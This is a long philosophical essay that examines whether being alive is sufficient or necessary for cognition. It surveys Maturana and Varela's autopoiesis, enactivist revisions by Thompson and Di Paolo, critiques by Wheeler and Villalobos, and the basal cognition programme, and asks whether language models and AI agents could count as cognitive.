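# Is cognition a process of life, and does it extend to artificial intelligence?

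## The two questions, and what life, cognition and intelligence mean in them

Cognition usually means perceiving, remembering, learning, deciding and similar activities. Psychologists have studied it mostly in people and in other animals with brains. Some biologists and philosophers hold that it is far older than brains. They think every living thing, even a single bacterium, has some of it, and that human intelligence elaborates on what cells already do. Their view raises a further question about artificial intelligence (AI), which now does much that only human minds could do before but, on most accounts, is not alive. AI might continue the intelligence of living things, or be something different in kind.

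Two cases illustrate the disagreement. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards sugar by comparing the concentration it senses now with the one it sensed a few seconds earlier. A language model, a computer program trained to predict text, writes out a proof of a theorem. In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described human thinking as the processing of symbols. By that standard, the program is a good candidate for cognition and the bacterium a poor one. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela equated living with cognition, so by their standard the bacterium qualifies and the program has no obvious claim. Other writers count both as cognitive. One can also call the program intelligent because it solves hard problems and still deny that it is cognitive.

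The dispute is partly about facts, such as whether a cell can learn, and partly about words. It rests on two questions that writers often treat as one: whether being alive is enough to make a thing cognitive, and whether a thing has to be alive to be cognitive.

### Life

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cognition spaces* that no definition of life has broad support, despite long effort in several disciplines. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks biology manages well enough without one. He describes life as a cluster of activities with two main sides. The first is metabolism, in which a living thing takes in raw materials and energy and uses them to control chemical reactions, maintaining its organisation against the physical tendency towards disorder. The second is reproduction and evolution. He thinks it is misguided to ask whether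 something must do both to be alive, or which side is primary. The two are distinct but have close historical ties, because metabolising systems that can also reproduce give evolution many copies to work on, and so become more common and more complex.

Most writers who tie cognition to life have metabolism in mind. Viruses reproduce and evolve without a metabolism of their own, so Godfrey-Smith leaves them out when he writes about organisms. A program could qualify as alive if copying and evolving are what count, but no ordinary program qualifies if a living thing must rebuild its own body out of raw materials. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) lists rival definitions of life, including the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's (life maintains its order by consuming free energy) and Maturana and Varela's autopoiesis (life is a network that produces its own components and its own boundary).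 It objects that such definitions carry over the constraints of life on Earth. Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software and other media, set those constraints aside decades ago, and some have long argued that digital organisms are alive.

The same paper reports an argument by De Collibus (2023) that language models are not alive, however well they write. Living things evolved intelligence as a tool for staying alive, so fluent writing is not evidence of life, and people can switch a model off and restart it without anything dying. De Collibus assumes that intelligence can occur without life, and the argument does not settle whether cognition is a process of life.

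### Cognition and intelligence

The computer scientist Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic (2025), in *Cognition and Intelligence*, sorts definitions of cognition into two traditions that developed in parallel and whose proponents seldom debate each other directly. In the human-centred tradition, which prevails in psychology and the philosophy of mind, cognition is the set of mental processes by which people acquire and use knowledge, such as perception, memory, reasoning and language. Some researchers in this tradition also apply the word to other animals with nervous systems. In the life-centred tradition, cognition is something an organism does with its whole body to keep itself going. Dodig-Crnkovic quotes a 2021 definition by Pamela Lyon, one of the main writers in this tradition. It covers the sensing and other information processing an organism uses to become familiar with features of its surroundings,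 value them, and deal with them productively to meet its existential needs, the most basic of which are survival, growth and reproduction.

By using the word "organism", Lyon's definition limits cognition to living things by stipulation, so a robot with every other item on the list would still fall outside it. Other definitions mention neither minds nor organisms. Solé and colleagues treat cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act upon information. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2019), in *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, calls it "the process of interpreting information in contexts that connect it with meaning", and says she made the definition to include humans, other organisms and technical devices.

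Solé and colleagues report the complaint that definitions this broad could extend cognition to anything that organises itself or responds to a signal. Godfrey-Smith uses the example of a digital camera. It senses and computes, but it does not control its own boundary or maintain a metabolism, and nothing it registers is good or bad for it. A bacterium's sensing helps it reach and keep some states and avoid others. Godfrey-Smith calls this "proto-cognition" and thinks it differs from mere computation for that reason. A reader who thinks the camera clearly lacks cognition has some reason to include life, or something close to it, in the definition.

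People also disagree about what a definition is for. In *Life-mind continuity* (2024), the philosopher Sebastian Oest contrasts two views. Evan Thompson holds that the concepts of cognition and life are themselves connected. Fred Keijzer treats living systems as a domain for research and expects findings there to revise the concept of cognition. Evidence about slime moulds could therefore change Keijzer's definition, but it is harder to see how it could change Thompson's.

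Cognition may also come in degrees, on either tradition's account. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises inferring from one failed task that a model lacks the corresponding ability altogether. Its examples are Shojaee et al. (2025), which concluded from failures on enlarged logic puzzles that "reasoning" models do not think, and Ullman (2023), which concluded from failures on altered tests that models have no grasp of other minds. Such inferences are valid only if an ability is either present at the human level or absent. Bacteria would fail all of these tests, and by the same reasoning that would not show that they lack cognition.

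Intelligence has a similar pair of meanings. Human-centred authors take it to be a part of cognition, the ability to reason, solve problems, learn and adapt. Psychologists measure it with test batteries, and Newell and Simon equated it with efficient search through the possible steps towards a solution. Life-centred authors take it to be an organism's competence at solving problems under novelty and uncertainty. Without the reference to an organism, this second definition becomes competence at reaching goals or solving problems when circumstances change, which can be applied to both bacteria and programs. Dodig-Crnkovic's later article, *Cognition and Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2026), distinguishes cognition, the ongoing organisation of a living system, from intelligence, the degree of competence that organisation achieves. She writes that present AI can have "engineered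 or derivative" intelligence without being cognitive in the biological sense.

Consciousness is separate from life, cognition and intelligence. A thing may sense, remember and solve problems whether or not it feels like anything to be that thing. Hayles told Jesse Damiani, in *When We Became Posthuman* (2025), that "you do not need to be conscious to be cognitive". Her evidence starts with people, who sit in chairs and lift forks without attending to how they do it. Godfrey-Smith finds proto-cognition in bacteria but adopts the view that subjective experience requires richer sensing and action. He considers biopsychism, the claim that everything alive has some experience, more radical but does not wholly dismiss it. Thompson is harder to classify, because the continuity he sees between life and mind includes experience as well as cognition.

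### Sufficient, necessary, both or neither

If every living thing is cognitive, then life is sufficient for cognition, but it doesn't follow that only living things are cognitive. Excluding machines requires the converse claim, that everything cognitive is alive, and this needs its own argument. The two claims also need different evidence. Experiments on learning in single cells bear on whether life is sufficient for cognition, but they cannot by themselves show that it is necessary.

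The two claims are easy to confuse because some famous statements seem to make both. Maturana and Varela wrote that every living system is a cognitive one, and that "living as a process is a process of cognition". Strictly, this means only that life is sufficient for cognition, and the wording "*a* process of cognition" leaves room for other such processes. The converse, that everything cognitive is alive, follows only if one adds that cognition is nothing other than living, and a critic who defines cognition differently can reject that premise.

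Together the two claims allow four positions.

| Is life sufficient for cognition? | Is life necessary for it? | The bacterium | The language model | Who holds the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Cognitive | Not cognitive | Thompson; Dodig-Crnkovic |
| Yes | No | Cognitive | Can be cognitive | Hayles; Agüera y Arcas |
| No | Yes | Being alive does not settle it | Not cognitive | "Weak continuity", as Godfrey-Smith defined it in 1994 |
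| No | No | Being alive does not settle it | Can be cognitive | Classical cognitive science |

Thompson belongs in the top row because, as Oest reports, he holds that all living things, and only living things, have minds. Dodig-Crnkovic's denial concerns current artificial systems, and she might reach a different verdict on one that organised and maintained itself.

Hayles says that all life forms, including viruses, have some cognitive capability, so she uses "life" more broadly than Godfrey-Smith does. She also argues that computers are "cognizers", from minimal ones running simple programs to much more sophisticated networked systems. The framework of her later book, *Bacteria to AI* (2025), covers some computational media, including AI.

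Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google who studies the foundations of intelligence, is harder to place in the second row. He writes more about intelligence than cognition. In an interview with John Gabrieli Buchet of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said that it makes little sense to deny intelligence to mushrooms or bacteria, and that language models have general intelligence too. But in another interview, *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?* (April Cashin-Garbutt, 2025), he said he is not sure that life and intelligence are different. If they were the same, an intelligent program would be alive, and he would belong in the top row, with a much broader idea of life than Thompson's. He is in the second row because the table uses the ordinary meaning of "alive".

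Godfrey-Smith formulated weak continuity to sort other people's views, so the third row does not necessarily represent his settled opinion. Tom Froese and Ezequiel Di Paolo come close to holding weak continuity. They belong to the enactive school, which descends from Maturana and Varela, but according to Oest they restrict cognition to living systems that have a nervous system.

In the last row, classical cognitive science defines cognition as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. Godfrey-Smith describes how this view displaced an older one, held by Aristotle and much later by Herbert Spencer and John Dewey, that treated life as the bridge between matter and mind. AI then seemed to show that a lifeless machine could carry out parts of cognition and perhaps, in time, all of it. Computation replaced life as the bridge, and few philosophers of mind thought they needed a theory of life.

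### Kinds of continuity between life and mind

Much of the literature puts these positions in terms of "continuity", and the standard vocabulary comes from Godfrey-Smith's 1994 essay on Spencer and Dewey. He distinguished three theses, which Oest sets out:

- *Methodological continuity*: to understand the mind, one has to understand the role it plays within whole living systems.
- *Weak continuity*: everything with a mind is alive, but some living things have no mind.
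- *Strong continuity*: life and mind share an abstract pattern of organisation, and the properties that characterise mind are an enriched version of those fundamental to life.

Methodological continuity is advice about research, and someone could follow it and still think that machines might have minds. The other two are claims about the world. Thompson's version, which he calls deep continuity, repeats the strong thesis and adds that life is "mind-like". The philosopher Michael Wheeler treats this opening statement of deep continuity as equivalent to strong continuity.

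Oest shows that accepting strong continuity does not require accepting weak continuity, although the labels suggest it does. Godfrey-Smith had reasoned that if the pattern of mind includes the pattern of life, then anything that thinks must have "a lot of what it takes to be alive". If that shared pattern is sufficient for life, every thinking thing is alive. But if life also requires other things, a thinking machine could have the pattern without being alive. Godfrey-Smith made clear in 1998 that he had meant a version of strong continuity that does imply the weak thesis. Others use the term differently. Wanja Wiese and Karl Friston accept strong continuity but deny that it makes life necessary for mind.

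Oest's remedy is to separate the question of which things are alive and which have minds (the *extension* of each term) from the question of which properties make something alive or minded (the *category*). People who agree on the first may not notice that they disagree on the second. Suppose biologists found some form of sensing and adjustment in every cell they examined. All known life would then be cognitive in a minimal sense, but perhaps for accidental reasons. Godfrey-Smith raises this possibility. A metabolism in an easy enough environment might manage without proto-cognition, at least until smarter competitors evolved. Competition would then explain why every surviving cell has it, and the finding would not show that life as such involves cognition.

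Oest combines the possible answers to both questions and arrives at thirteen versions of the life–mind relation, rather than the usual two or three. The field may not need that many. His more serious criticism is that nobody has explained "enrichment", the term that strong continuity depends on. Without an account of how a property can be enriched and remain the same property, it is hard to say what would count against strong continuity.

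### Three ways in which AI could be continuous with living intelligence

Continuity is also a relation between particular things. Within biology, Oest distinguishes four kinds: between bodily and cognitive functioning in one organism, among species alive today, across an individual's growth, and across the evolution of lineages. A gradual history can lead to a sharp difference in function, so whether there is continuity of one kind doesn't determine whether there is continuity of the others. Claims about AI concern at least three different relations.

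*Shared descent* is the easiest to grant, because people built AI and language models learn from text that people wrote. In *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning* (2020), the biologist Predrag Slijepcevic holds that all organisms are cognitive agents and describes AI as a derivative of human intelligence. But a pocket watch also derives from human intelligence, so we can infer little about what AI is like from its descent alone.

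*Shared organisation* is the relation that strong continuity asserts between life and mind, applied here to machines. Whether AI has it depends on which feature of living things one takes to be basic. If the feature is self-production, a language model appears to lack it. Agüera y Arcas takes it to be computation, above all prediction, and on that view models and organisms do fundamentally the same thing. Two observers could therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it shares the organisation of living things.

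*A place on the same scale* is a weaker requirement. We can rank a star and a bowl of soup by temperature without implying that they have a common origin or a similar structure. Solé and colleagues propose to compare cells, brains, artificial agents and groups of people working with AI in a common landscape, which makes a common scale conceivable but does not yet provide one. They draw three separate "cognition spaces", one for living systems without neurons, one for nervous systems and artificial agents, and one for pairings of humans and AI, so a bacterium and a language model do not appear in the same diagram. The axes of the first space are spatial, computational and developmental complexity, and positions in it are only relative, with no measured distances.

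Something can have one of these relations without the others. An organism that arose on another planet would share life's organisation but not our descent. AI has the descent, but whether it has either of the other relations is disputed.

### What a language model is, and what an agent adds

A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Most current models use a design called the transformer. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) describes their basic training as the prediction of upcoming text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. A training algorithm then slightly adjusts the connection strengths to make the actual next piece more probable. Training repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Developers usually add a second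 stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (noted in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, 2026), which strengthens the kinds of answer people prefer.

The model writes by selecting a next piece according to its probabilities, adding it to the passage and repeating the step. Given room, it can write out intermediate steps of reasoning and use them as it continues. Its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, works like a short-term memory. Agüera y Arcas, whose team at Google was building next-word prediction for phone keyboards in 2015, told Buchet that he had not expected this method to lead to general intelligence and knew of nobody at the time who claimed it would.

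The products that people use contain more than the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists the additions: surrounding software, tools, document retrieval, external memory, rules for choosing the output, and action in a closed loop. An AI agent combines these. A user states a goal in words, and the model writes a command, such as a search or a piece of code to run. The surrounding software carries out the command and returns the result to the model as new text, which the model uses to write its next command, and this can continue for many steps. The model alone turns text into more text and does nothing between requests, whereas an agent has counterparts of sensing and acting and can keep notes that outlast its context window. People still supply its electricity and hardware, and usually its goals.

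## The view that living is itself cognition: autopoiesis and the enactive approach

The claim that living is itself cognition goes back to Maturana's *Biology of Cognition* (1970), which he republished ten years later in a book with Varela. Maturana was already well known for his work on the frog's retina. Varela was his student in Santiago and then his colleague, according to *How to characterize the living*. They wanted to say what distinguishes living things from everything else, and came to think that the answer also explained what knowing is. Without an argument, the claim that "living as a process is a process of cognition" would look like a stipulation. The argument for it begins with the chemistry of a cell.

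### A network that makes itself

A bacterium takes in sugar and other molecules and builds proteins and fats from them. Some of the proteins are enzymes, which speed up the reactions that make more proteins and fats. The fats form a membrane, which keeps the enzymes and other ingredients close enough together for the reactions to continue. The reactions and the membrane therefore depend on each other.

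Maturana and Varela named this circular arrangement autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-producing. *Patterns of Life* (Varela, 1997) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components. Those components continually regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in the space where it exists.

A car factory is also a network of production processes, but it produces cars. Its presses, walls and workers come from elsewhere, and the cars don't help replace a worn-out press. The theory's term for such a system is allopoietic. *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, a glossary of the theory's terms, traces the prefix to the Greek for "other".

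The molecules in a bacterium come and go while the bacterium remains. Maturana (1978), in *Cognition*, describes this by separating organisation from structure. Organisation is the set of relations that makes a thing a member of its class, while structure is the actual parts and relations of the individual at a given moment. A bacterium can change its structure by adding a new protein to its membrane and stay alive, but it is dead if it loses its autopoietic organisation. Reproduction is secondary on this view, because a unit must exist before it can be reproduced.

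In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe used a computer simulation to show how little such a network needs. Particles of raw material and a few catalysts move at random on a two-dimensional grid. The catalysts turn raw material into links, which join into chains and eventually decay. Raw material passes through a chain easily, but loose links rarely do and catalysts never do. Some chains close into a loop around a catalyst, which keeps making links inside it. When part of the loop decays, a loose link that the loop has kept from drifting away can fill the gap. The chemist Pier Luigi Luisi and his group later built a similar system from real molecules, in which tiny droplets host a reaction that makes more of the soap-like substance enclosing them.

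### From staying alive to knowing

Maturana extends this theory of life to cognition by asking what people observe when they credit something with knowledge. His answer is effective action in some domain. He avoids defining cognition in terms of true beliefs or mental representations because that would decide in advance what cognition is. Explaining cognition then means explaining how a living thing acts effectively.

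Maturana's explanation depends on the claim that when something affects a system from outside, the system's own structure determines what happens in it. Sugar molecules leave a glass bead unchanged, but when they bind to receptors on a bacterium, the bacterium keeps swimming in the same direction. The sugar triggers this response but does not specify it. Maturana calls such an event a perturbation if the system's organisation survives and a destructive interaction if it does not. He denies that "instructive" interactions, in which the outside influence specifies the result, occur in any system that science can study. If a system did take instruction, a scientist's instruments would determine what he found in it, just as King Midas's touch turned everything to gold.

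Perturbations still shape an organism over time. Each one triggers one of the changes that the organism's present structure allows, and the altered structure responds differently to the next perturbation. Over a lifetime, and over generations of reproduction with variation, organisms come to fit their surroundings. Maturana calls this fit structural coupling, and organisms that lose it disintegrate.

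A cell's structure determines everything the cell does, and it can remain a cell only if its changes preserve its autopoiesis. The behaviour an observer sees as effective is therefore the cell's autopoiesis continuing in its surroundings. Maturana concludes that, for a living system, "to live is to cognite". On this account, a nervous system enlarges the range of states in which an animal can stay alive, and so the range of situations it can cope with, but it does not create cognition.

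He compares the organism to a pilot who lands in zero visibility by keeping the readings on his dials within limits. When his wife and friends praise the landing, he replies that he was not flying but only watching the dials. Similarly, the bacterium keeps its chemistry going, and somebody at a microscope sees it looking for food.

The argument explains knowing without putting a knower inside the cell to read signals and give orders. It also implies, as Maturana accepts, that truth and falsity exist only relative to an observer's expectations. A dog that plays with a slipper has not misunderstood the slipper. A student who is supposed to find a tower's height from an altimeter's reading, but instead uses the instrument's length to triangulate, has not made a mistake either. Both have acted as their structure determined. Readers who think that whatever can know must also be able to get things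 wrong will feel that Maturana has explained survival rather than knowledge.

The argument is also limited to living systems. Maturana asks how they act effectively, so his question excludes machines that act effectively. Even if the argument works, it shows only that life is sufficient for cognition.

### Significance, purpose and better or worse

Varela later tried to show that things have significance for the cell itself and not only for an observer. He argues that when a cell makes itself a distinct unit, it also creates a standpoint from which events matter. Chemistry and physics can describe how sucrose affects a bacterium's membrane and how its flagella beat, but those facts alone do not make sucrose food. Sucrose is food because the bacterium swims towards it and uses it to go on existing. Varela therefore distinguishes an organism's *environment*, which an observer can describe without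 mentioning the organism, from its *world*, which is what has significance for it.

This is why Varela calls cells cognitive. Philosophers often treat intentionality, the directedness of mental states towards things, as a mark of the mind. Varela proposes that it begins in the relation between a self-producing unit and what it lacks. A shortage of some nutrient or a tear in the membrane triggers an action that tends to correct it. In 1997 he still insisted that this implied no purpose in nature.

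By 2002 Varela had changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, he and Andreas Weber took up Immanuel Kant's description of an organism as a "natural purpose", a whole whose parts exist for and by means of one another. The parts of a watch also serve the whole, but a watchmaker made them and supplied the purpose, whereas the parts of an organism produce each other. Kant thought people can't avoid judging organisms this way but can never establish that nature really contains purposes. Weber and Varela replied that autopoiesis explains how nature can contain them, because a system that exists only by producing itself has an intrinsic goal, its own continuation, which no designer has to supply.

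In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out a gap in this account. A bacterium in rich broth and one an hour from starvation both still produce themselves, so both are fully autopoietic. A cell remains so until it dies. Wheeler (2011) explains in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?* that this gives the cell an all-or-nothing norm of survival. Such a norm cannot explain why more sugar is better than less, or why a threat is worth avoiding before it kills.

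Di Paolo's remedy was adaptivity, a system's ability to register that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and to act to reverse the drift before it reaches them. Such a system responds to events according to what they mean for its continued existence, which enactive writers call sense-making.

The standard example is again the swimming bacterium, which Thompson describes in *Living Ways of Sense Making* (2011). The cell swims straight when its flagella turn in coordination, forming a propeller, and tumbles at random when they lose coordination. It keeps its direction while the nutrient level rises and goes back to tumbling when the level falls. By repeating this, it can travel a long way towards better conditions.

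The example fits Di Paolo's definition less well than the literature suggests, because the receptors measure chemicals outside the cell rather than how well the cell is doing. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. The behaviour usually helps the cell survive, because evolution has favoured bacteria with useful receptors, but that is weaker than the cell monitoring its own viability. Bacteria also adjust their metabolism to their internal state, which may be a better example.

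### Thompson, Jonas and experience

Thompson's deep continuity combines these repairs with a claim about experience, which he takes from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas started from metabolism. A cell constantly replaces its matter, so it is never simply identical with that matter, yet it must keep acquiring more to exist. He called this "needful freedom". Because the cell must act to survive and can fail, events are favourable or unfavourable to it. Jonas saw in this the first traces of human concerns: a self distinct from its surroundings, and an orientation towards the future, because the cell always needs something it does not yet have.

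Thompson sums up the view in the proposition that living is "sense-making in precarious conditions". He follows Di Paolo in using "precarious" to mean that the processes in a living thing would run down if removed from the network that sustains them. If a cell is broken open, for example, its working parts diffuse into a molecular soup. Thompson intends the proposition to bring out how life appears to living beings, rather than to serve as a definition, since he agrees with Jonas that "life can be known only by life".

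Biologists can check the claim about precariousness in cells, but the claim about experience is harder to assess. Perhaps people can recognise a bacterium as a self with needs only because they have needs of their own. That would be a fact about human understanding and would not show that a bacterium has anything resembling experience. Thompson wrote more cautiously in *Mind in Life* (2007), where he set out deep continuity, of human existence as an "enriched version" of structures found in all life.

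### Whether a self-producing thing could fail to be cognitive

Luisi's laboratory work led to an objection to the original claim that living is itself cognition. In 2004 the philosopher Michel Bitbol and Luisi compared a bacterium with a vesicle, a hollow sphere of fatty molecules. The vesicle takes up a precursor from the water and converts it into more of the molecules that form its wall, so it produces its own boundary and is autopoietic in a minimal sense. But this is the only reaction it can carry out, whereas a bacterium exchanges many substances with its surroundings and can sometimes change its metabolism to use a new one. Bitbol and Luisi concluded that minimal autopoiesis falls short of even the lowest level of cognition. Life requires both autopoiesis and cognition, so autopoiesis alone is not sufficient for life.

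Paul Bourgine and John Stewart reached a related result in the same year by defining autopoiesis and cognition separately. They defined a system as cognitive if its sensory inputs trigger actions in a specific way that keeps the system viable. This definition does not require the system to make its own parts. A system could therefore have either property without the other, and they proposed that a system with both is alive.

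A defender of Maturana could reply that the vesicle is not autopoietic, because his definition requires a network of production processes, and one reaction that thickens a wall is hardly a network. Thompson notes that such vesicles have no metabolism. This reply defends the equation against the vesicle example, but not against the possibility Godfrey-Smith raised of metabolism without proto-cognition.

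In *Mind in Life*, Thompson responded by describing life as autopoiesis plus cognition, with cognition understood as sense-making. By 2011 he was dissatisfied with that formula, which seemed simply to equate mind with life. He now prefers to say that living is sense-making and that cognition is one kind of sense-making. A single cell makes sense of its surroundings, but it is not cognitive if "cognitive" means being directed towards objects as having more to them than appears at any one moment. In this sense of the word, he no longer holds that all living things are cognitive, though he cares little about settling its meaning.

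Froese and Di Paolo also require more than sense-making, so they restrict cognition to living systems with a nervous system. They reason that neural activity can form self-sustaining patterns of its own, so that an animal's behaviour is no longer guided only by its metabolic needs. For example, a person may feel compelled to finish a crossword even though doing so serves no metabolic need. If they are right, the bacterium has a precursor of cognition but not cognition itself, and Maturana's sentence is false as it stands.

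### Whether purpose follows from the mechanism

Some critics think the original theory was sounder than later attempts to repair it. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, argue that enactive writers add purpose to Maturana's account without justifying it. Both sides begin with the same loop, which includes the surrounding water. How a bacterium moves depends on what it senses, and what it senses depends on how it moves. Thompson concludes that the bacterium is a self directed towards its world, whereas Maturana concludes that the loop has no inside or outside and that only an observer divides it into organism and environment.

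Villalobos and Ward side with Maturana. A circle, unlike an arrow, has no start and points nowhere, so if the bacterium's activity is circular, the circularity cannot be what directs it at the sugar. The bacterium's selectivity, its responsiveness to some things and not others, cannot be what directs it either. A candle flame depends on oxygen and is unaffected by argon, but nobody thinks it seeks or values oxygen. Perhaps circularity and selectivity produce purpose when they occur together, but then, Villalobos and Ward say, enactivists have to explain how.

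They also find no basis in Maturana for treating organisms as self-determining and machines as determined from outside. Thompson's example of outside determination is a bank machine, which does what its designers intended. But Maturana held that every physical system reacts according to its own structure, and he illustrated this with push-button machines. Someone who starts a tape recorder triggers it but does not instruct it.

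An enactivist would probably object first that Villalobos and Ward set adaptivity aside. A flame does nothing to improve its situation when the wax runs low, whereas a bacterium changes course. Thompson grants that sugar draws the bacterium along as much as the bacterium seeks it out. But organisms can adjust this interaction in ways that their surroundings usually can't, "like a bird gliding on the wind". The interaction therefore lacks the symmetry that the comparison with a circle depends on.

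A thermostat also counteracts drift, so regulation alone can't be the source of purpose either. Enactivists answer that a thermostat won't fall apart if the room gets cold, while a bacterium will if it fails to find food. Self-production and regulation together do distinguish a bacterium from both a flame and a thermostat. Villalobos and Ward can still ask why this difference amounts to purpose rather than just a more complex mechanism. They allow that some other argument might justify talk of purpose, but more facts about bacteria seem unlikely to settle the matter.

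### Whether mind is already present in life

Wheeler accepts that life and mind are continuous but doubts that Thompson describes the relation correctly. His criticism concerns autonomy, a technical term for a network whose processes depend on one another and together form a distinct unit. *Mind in Life* counts nervous systems, immune systems and insect colonies as autonomous, although none of them builds a physical boundary around itself as a cell does. In the book, autonomy and adaptivity are enough for sense-making, which it equates with cognition, while life also requires material self-production. Wheeler observes that this makes life an enriched form of cognition, when the thesis was supposed to be that mind is an enriched form of life.

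Other passages in the book suggest that autonomy does require a self-made physical boundary. If so, life and cognition are the same thing, and the enrichment takes place entirely within the mental. Wheeler thinks this comes close to panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere in nature, and that it hides the problem of how mind arose instead of solving it.

Wheeler prefers a continuity that starts from something without a mind, and he summarises it as "life is in mind, but mind is not in life". His example is how genes contribute to development. A Mississippi alligator's sex depends on the temperature of the nest, so its genes do not fully specify the outcome, but Wheeler argues that they can still represent it against a background of other causes. Neural states play a similar part when someone drives to San Jose by following road signs, since the signs also help determine the route. If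 both descriptions are right, minds reuse a pattern already present in development, and this does not require genes to think.

Thompson's revised position is closer to Wheeler's, because it now includes a step from sense-making in cells to cognition in some animals. But they still disagree. Thompson continues to describe sense-making in terms of significance and norms, and he is suspicious of the language of representation and information that Wheeler relies on.

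### What the versions require of an artificial system

None of these writers excludes machines merely because they are not made of proteins and fats. Varela wanted a definition of life general enough to cover organisms in other solar systems and any that people might eventually make. The versions of this view differ in what an artificial system would have to do to qualify.

| Version | What makes a system cognitive | What an artificial system would need |
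|---|---|---|
| Maturana | Autopoiesis | To produce its own parts and boundary |
| Di Paolo; Thompson in 2007, on the stricter reading | Autopoiesis and adaptivity | The same, and to act against its own drift towards breakdown |
| Thompson in 2007, on Wheeler's main reading | Autonomy and adaptivity | To sustain and regulate itself as a network, without necessarily building a body |
| Bourgine and Stewart | Sensing that triggers actions which keep the system viable | Such a loop of sensing and action, with no need for self-production |
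| Froese and Di Paolo | A living body with a nervous system | Both, or artificial equivalents |

By the first standard, a language model is in the same category as the car factory, because it produces text and not the computers it runs on. The standards in the third and fourth rows are more permissive. Wheeler imagines a robot that is autonomous and adaptive but has no self-producing parts. On his main reading of Thompson, the robot would be cognitive, but its purposes would come from outside, because Thompson holds that only autopoiesis gives a system goals of its own.

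Whether software could be autopoietic depends on what "producing" means. Tom Froese and John Stewart argued in 2010 that the theory had inherited the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's idea that a system's material is irrelevant, in which case a program might qualify. Bich and Arnellos reject that reading in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology* (2012). Ashby studied how systems with fixed parts change their states, while a cell's parts are unstable and its processes keep transforming and remaking them. They conclude that autopoiesis can occur only among components that behave this way, as molecules do.

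The founders left this point partly open. Varela describes the 1974 grid simulation as an attempt to produce a minimal autopoietic system, but says simulations can only help a theory of life and can't reconstitute life itself. Maturana defines a living system as an autopoietic system "in the physical space". That wording allows for autopoietic systems in other spaces, such as a computer's memory, that would not be alive. His argument that living is cognition does not establish whether those systems would be cognitive.

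## The view that cognition is a set of capacities that began in single cells

Maturana and his successors tried to derive cognition from the organisation that makes a thing alive. A second group of biologists and philosophers also finds cognition in bacteria, but without relying on a theory of life. They look in organisms without brains for abilities that psychologists study in animals, such as memory and learning. They call this work basal cognition, because biologists call a lineage basal if it branched off early in the tree of life.

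The name "basal cognition" comes from a 2018 workshop in Austria, although biologists were already studying the behaviour of microbes in the nineteenth century. Lyon and Cheng (2023), in *Basal cognition*, describe it as "a method, not a kind of cognition". Researchers find the simplest organism that shows a particular ability, work out how it does so, and test the resulting principles on more complex organisms. Neuroscientists already study the sea slug *Aplysia* in this way to learn about human memory.

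Sims (2023), in *The Principle of Dynamic Holism*, sees it as the programme's strength that its hypotheses can fail experimental tests. If some microbe turned out not to learn, the programme would lose one example but could continue. It is harder to think of an experiment that would count against Maturana's view that living and cognition are the same process. Sims also warns that experimenters tend to borrow stimuli from animal research that may be irrelevant to a microbe, so negative results can mislead too.

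### Starting from biology instead of from people

Lyon, one of the workshop's organisers, calls the human-centred way of studying cognition *anthropogenic* and the life-centred way *biogenic*. The biogenic approach starts from the conditions in which organisms live and asks what they do that might require cognition. To survive, every organism has to obtain matter and energy, avoid damage, and tell useful things from harmful ones. Lyon thinks a full account needs both approaches, but also that researchers have measured cognition against the human case far more than they have any other biological function.

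Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, compares cognition with respiration. People first took an interest in breathing because they die without it. Biologists then studied other species and found that the underlying chemistry is very widely shared. They now accept that bacteria respire even though bacteria have no lungs. By contrast, biologists discovered a form of memory in bacteria in the early 1970s, but Lyon writes that four decades later even microbiologists rarely accepted it as relevant to memory in animals.

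A weakness of the comparison is that biologists could extend the word "respiration" to bacteria because they had identified the reactions involved, whereas nobody has identified a comparable process for cognition. Lyon therefore needs a definition, and hers ties cognition to an organism's existential goals. It extends one by the psychologist Sara Shettleworth, who defines cognition as the set of mechanisms by which animals take in, process, store and use information about their surroundings. Lyon's version replaces "animals" with "an organism", which includes bacteria, and adds the clause about existential goals, which excludes devices that process information but have no needs. *Reframing cognition* (Lyon, Keijzer and colleagues, 2021) presents this as a working definition, meant to get experiments started.

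### The toolkit

They also propose dividing cognition into a toolkit of capacities and studying each more or less independently. Lyon's 2015 version has eight capacities. One is behaviour, by which an organism changes its relation to its surroundings or its own internal state. The table gives the other seven, each with the narrower sense the word often has when people apply it to themselves.

| Capacity | Broad, biological sense | Narrow, human sense |
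|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Recognising features of the surroundings that matter for survival | Perceiving things by means of concepts |
| Valence | Responding to a situation as attractive, repellent or neutral | The same, with an appraisal of it as good or bad |
| Memory | Keeping information about the past for any length of time | Keeping information that no longer depends on an immediate stimulus |
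| Learning | Changing behaviour because of experience | Conditioning, or changing the rules that govern behaviour |
| Anticipation | Acting on an early sign of what is likely to happen next | Planning, with expectations one can be aware of |
| Decision making | Combining several signals to select a behaviour | Rational choice and abstract thinking |
| Communication | Interacting with others to mutual profit, including starting joint action | Speech and writing, with symbols and grammar |

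The broad senses are easy to satisfy, and some are too easy. A footprint keeps information about the past, so it would have memory if the middle column gave the full definition. Lyon can exclude it because the mud doesn't use the information and has no needs. The toolkit therefore depends on her definition of cognition, and someone who rejects the clause about existential goals can't use the list alone to separate organisms from other things.

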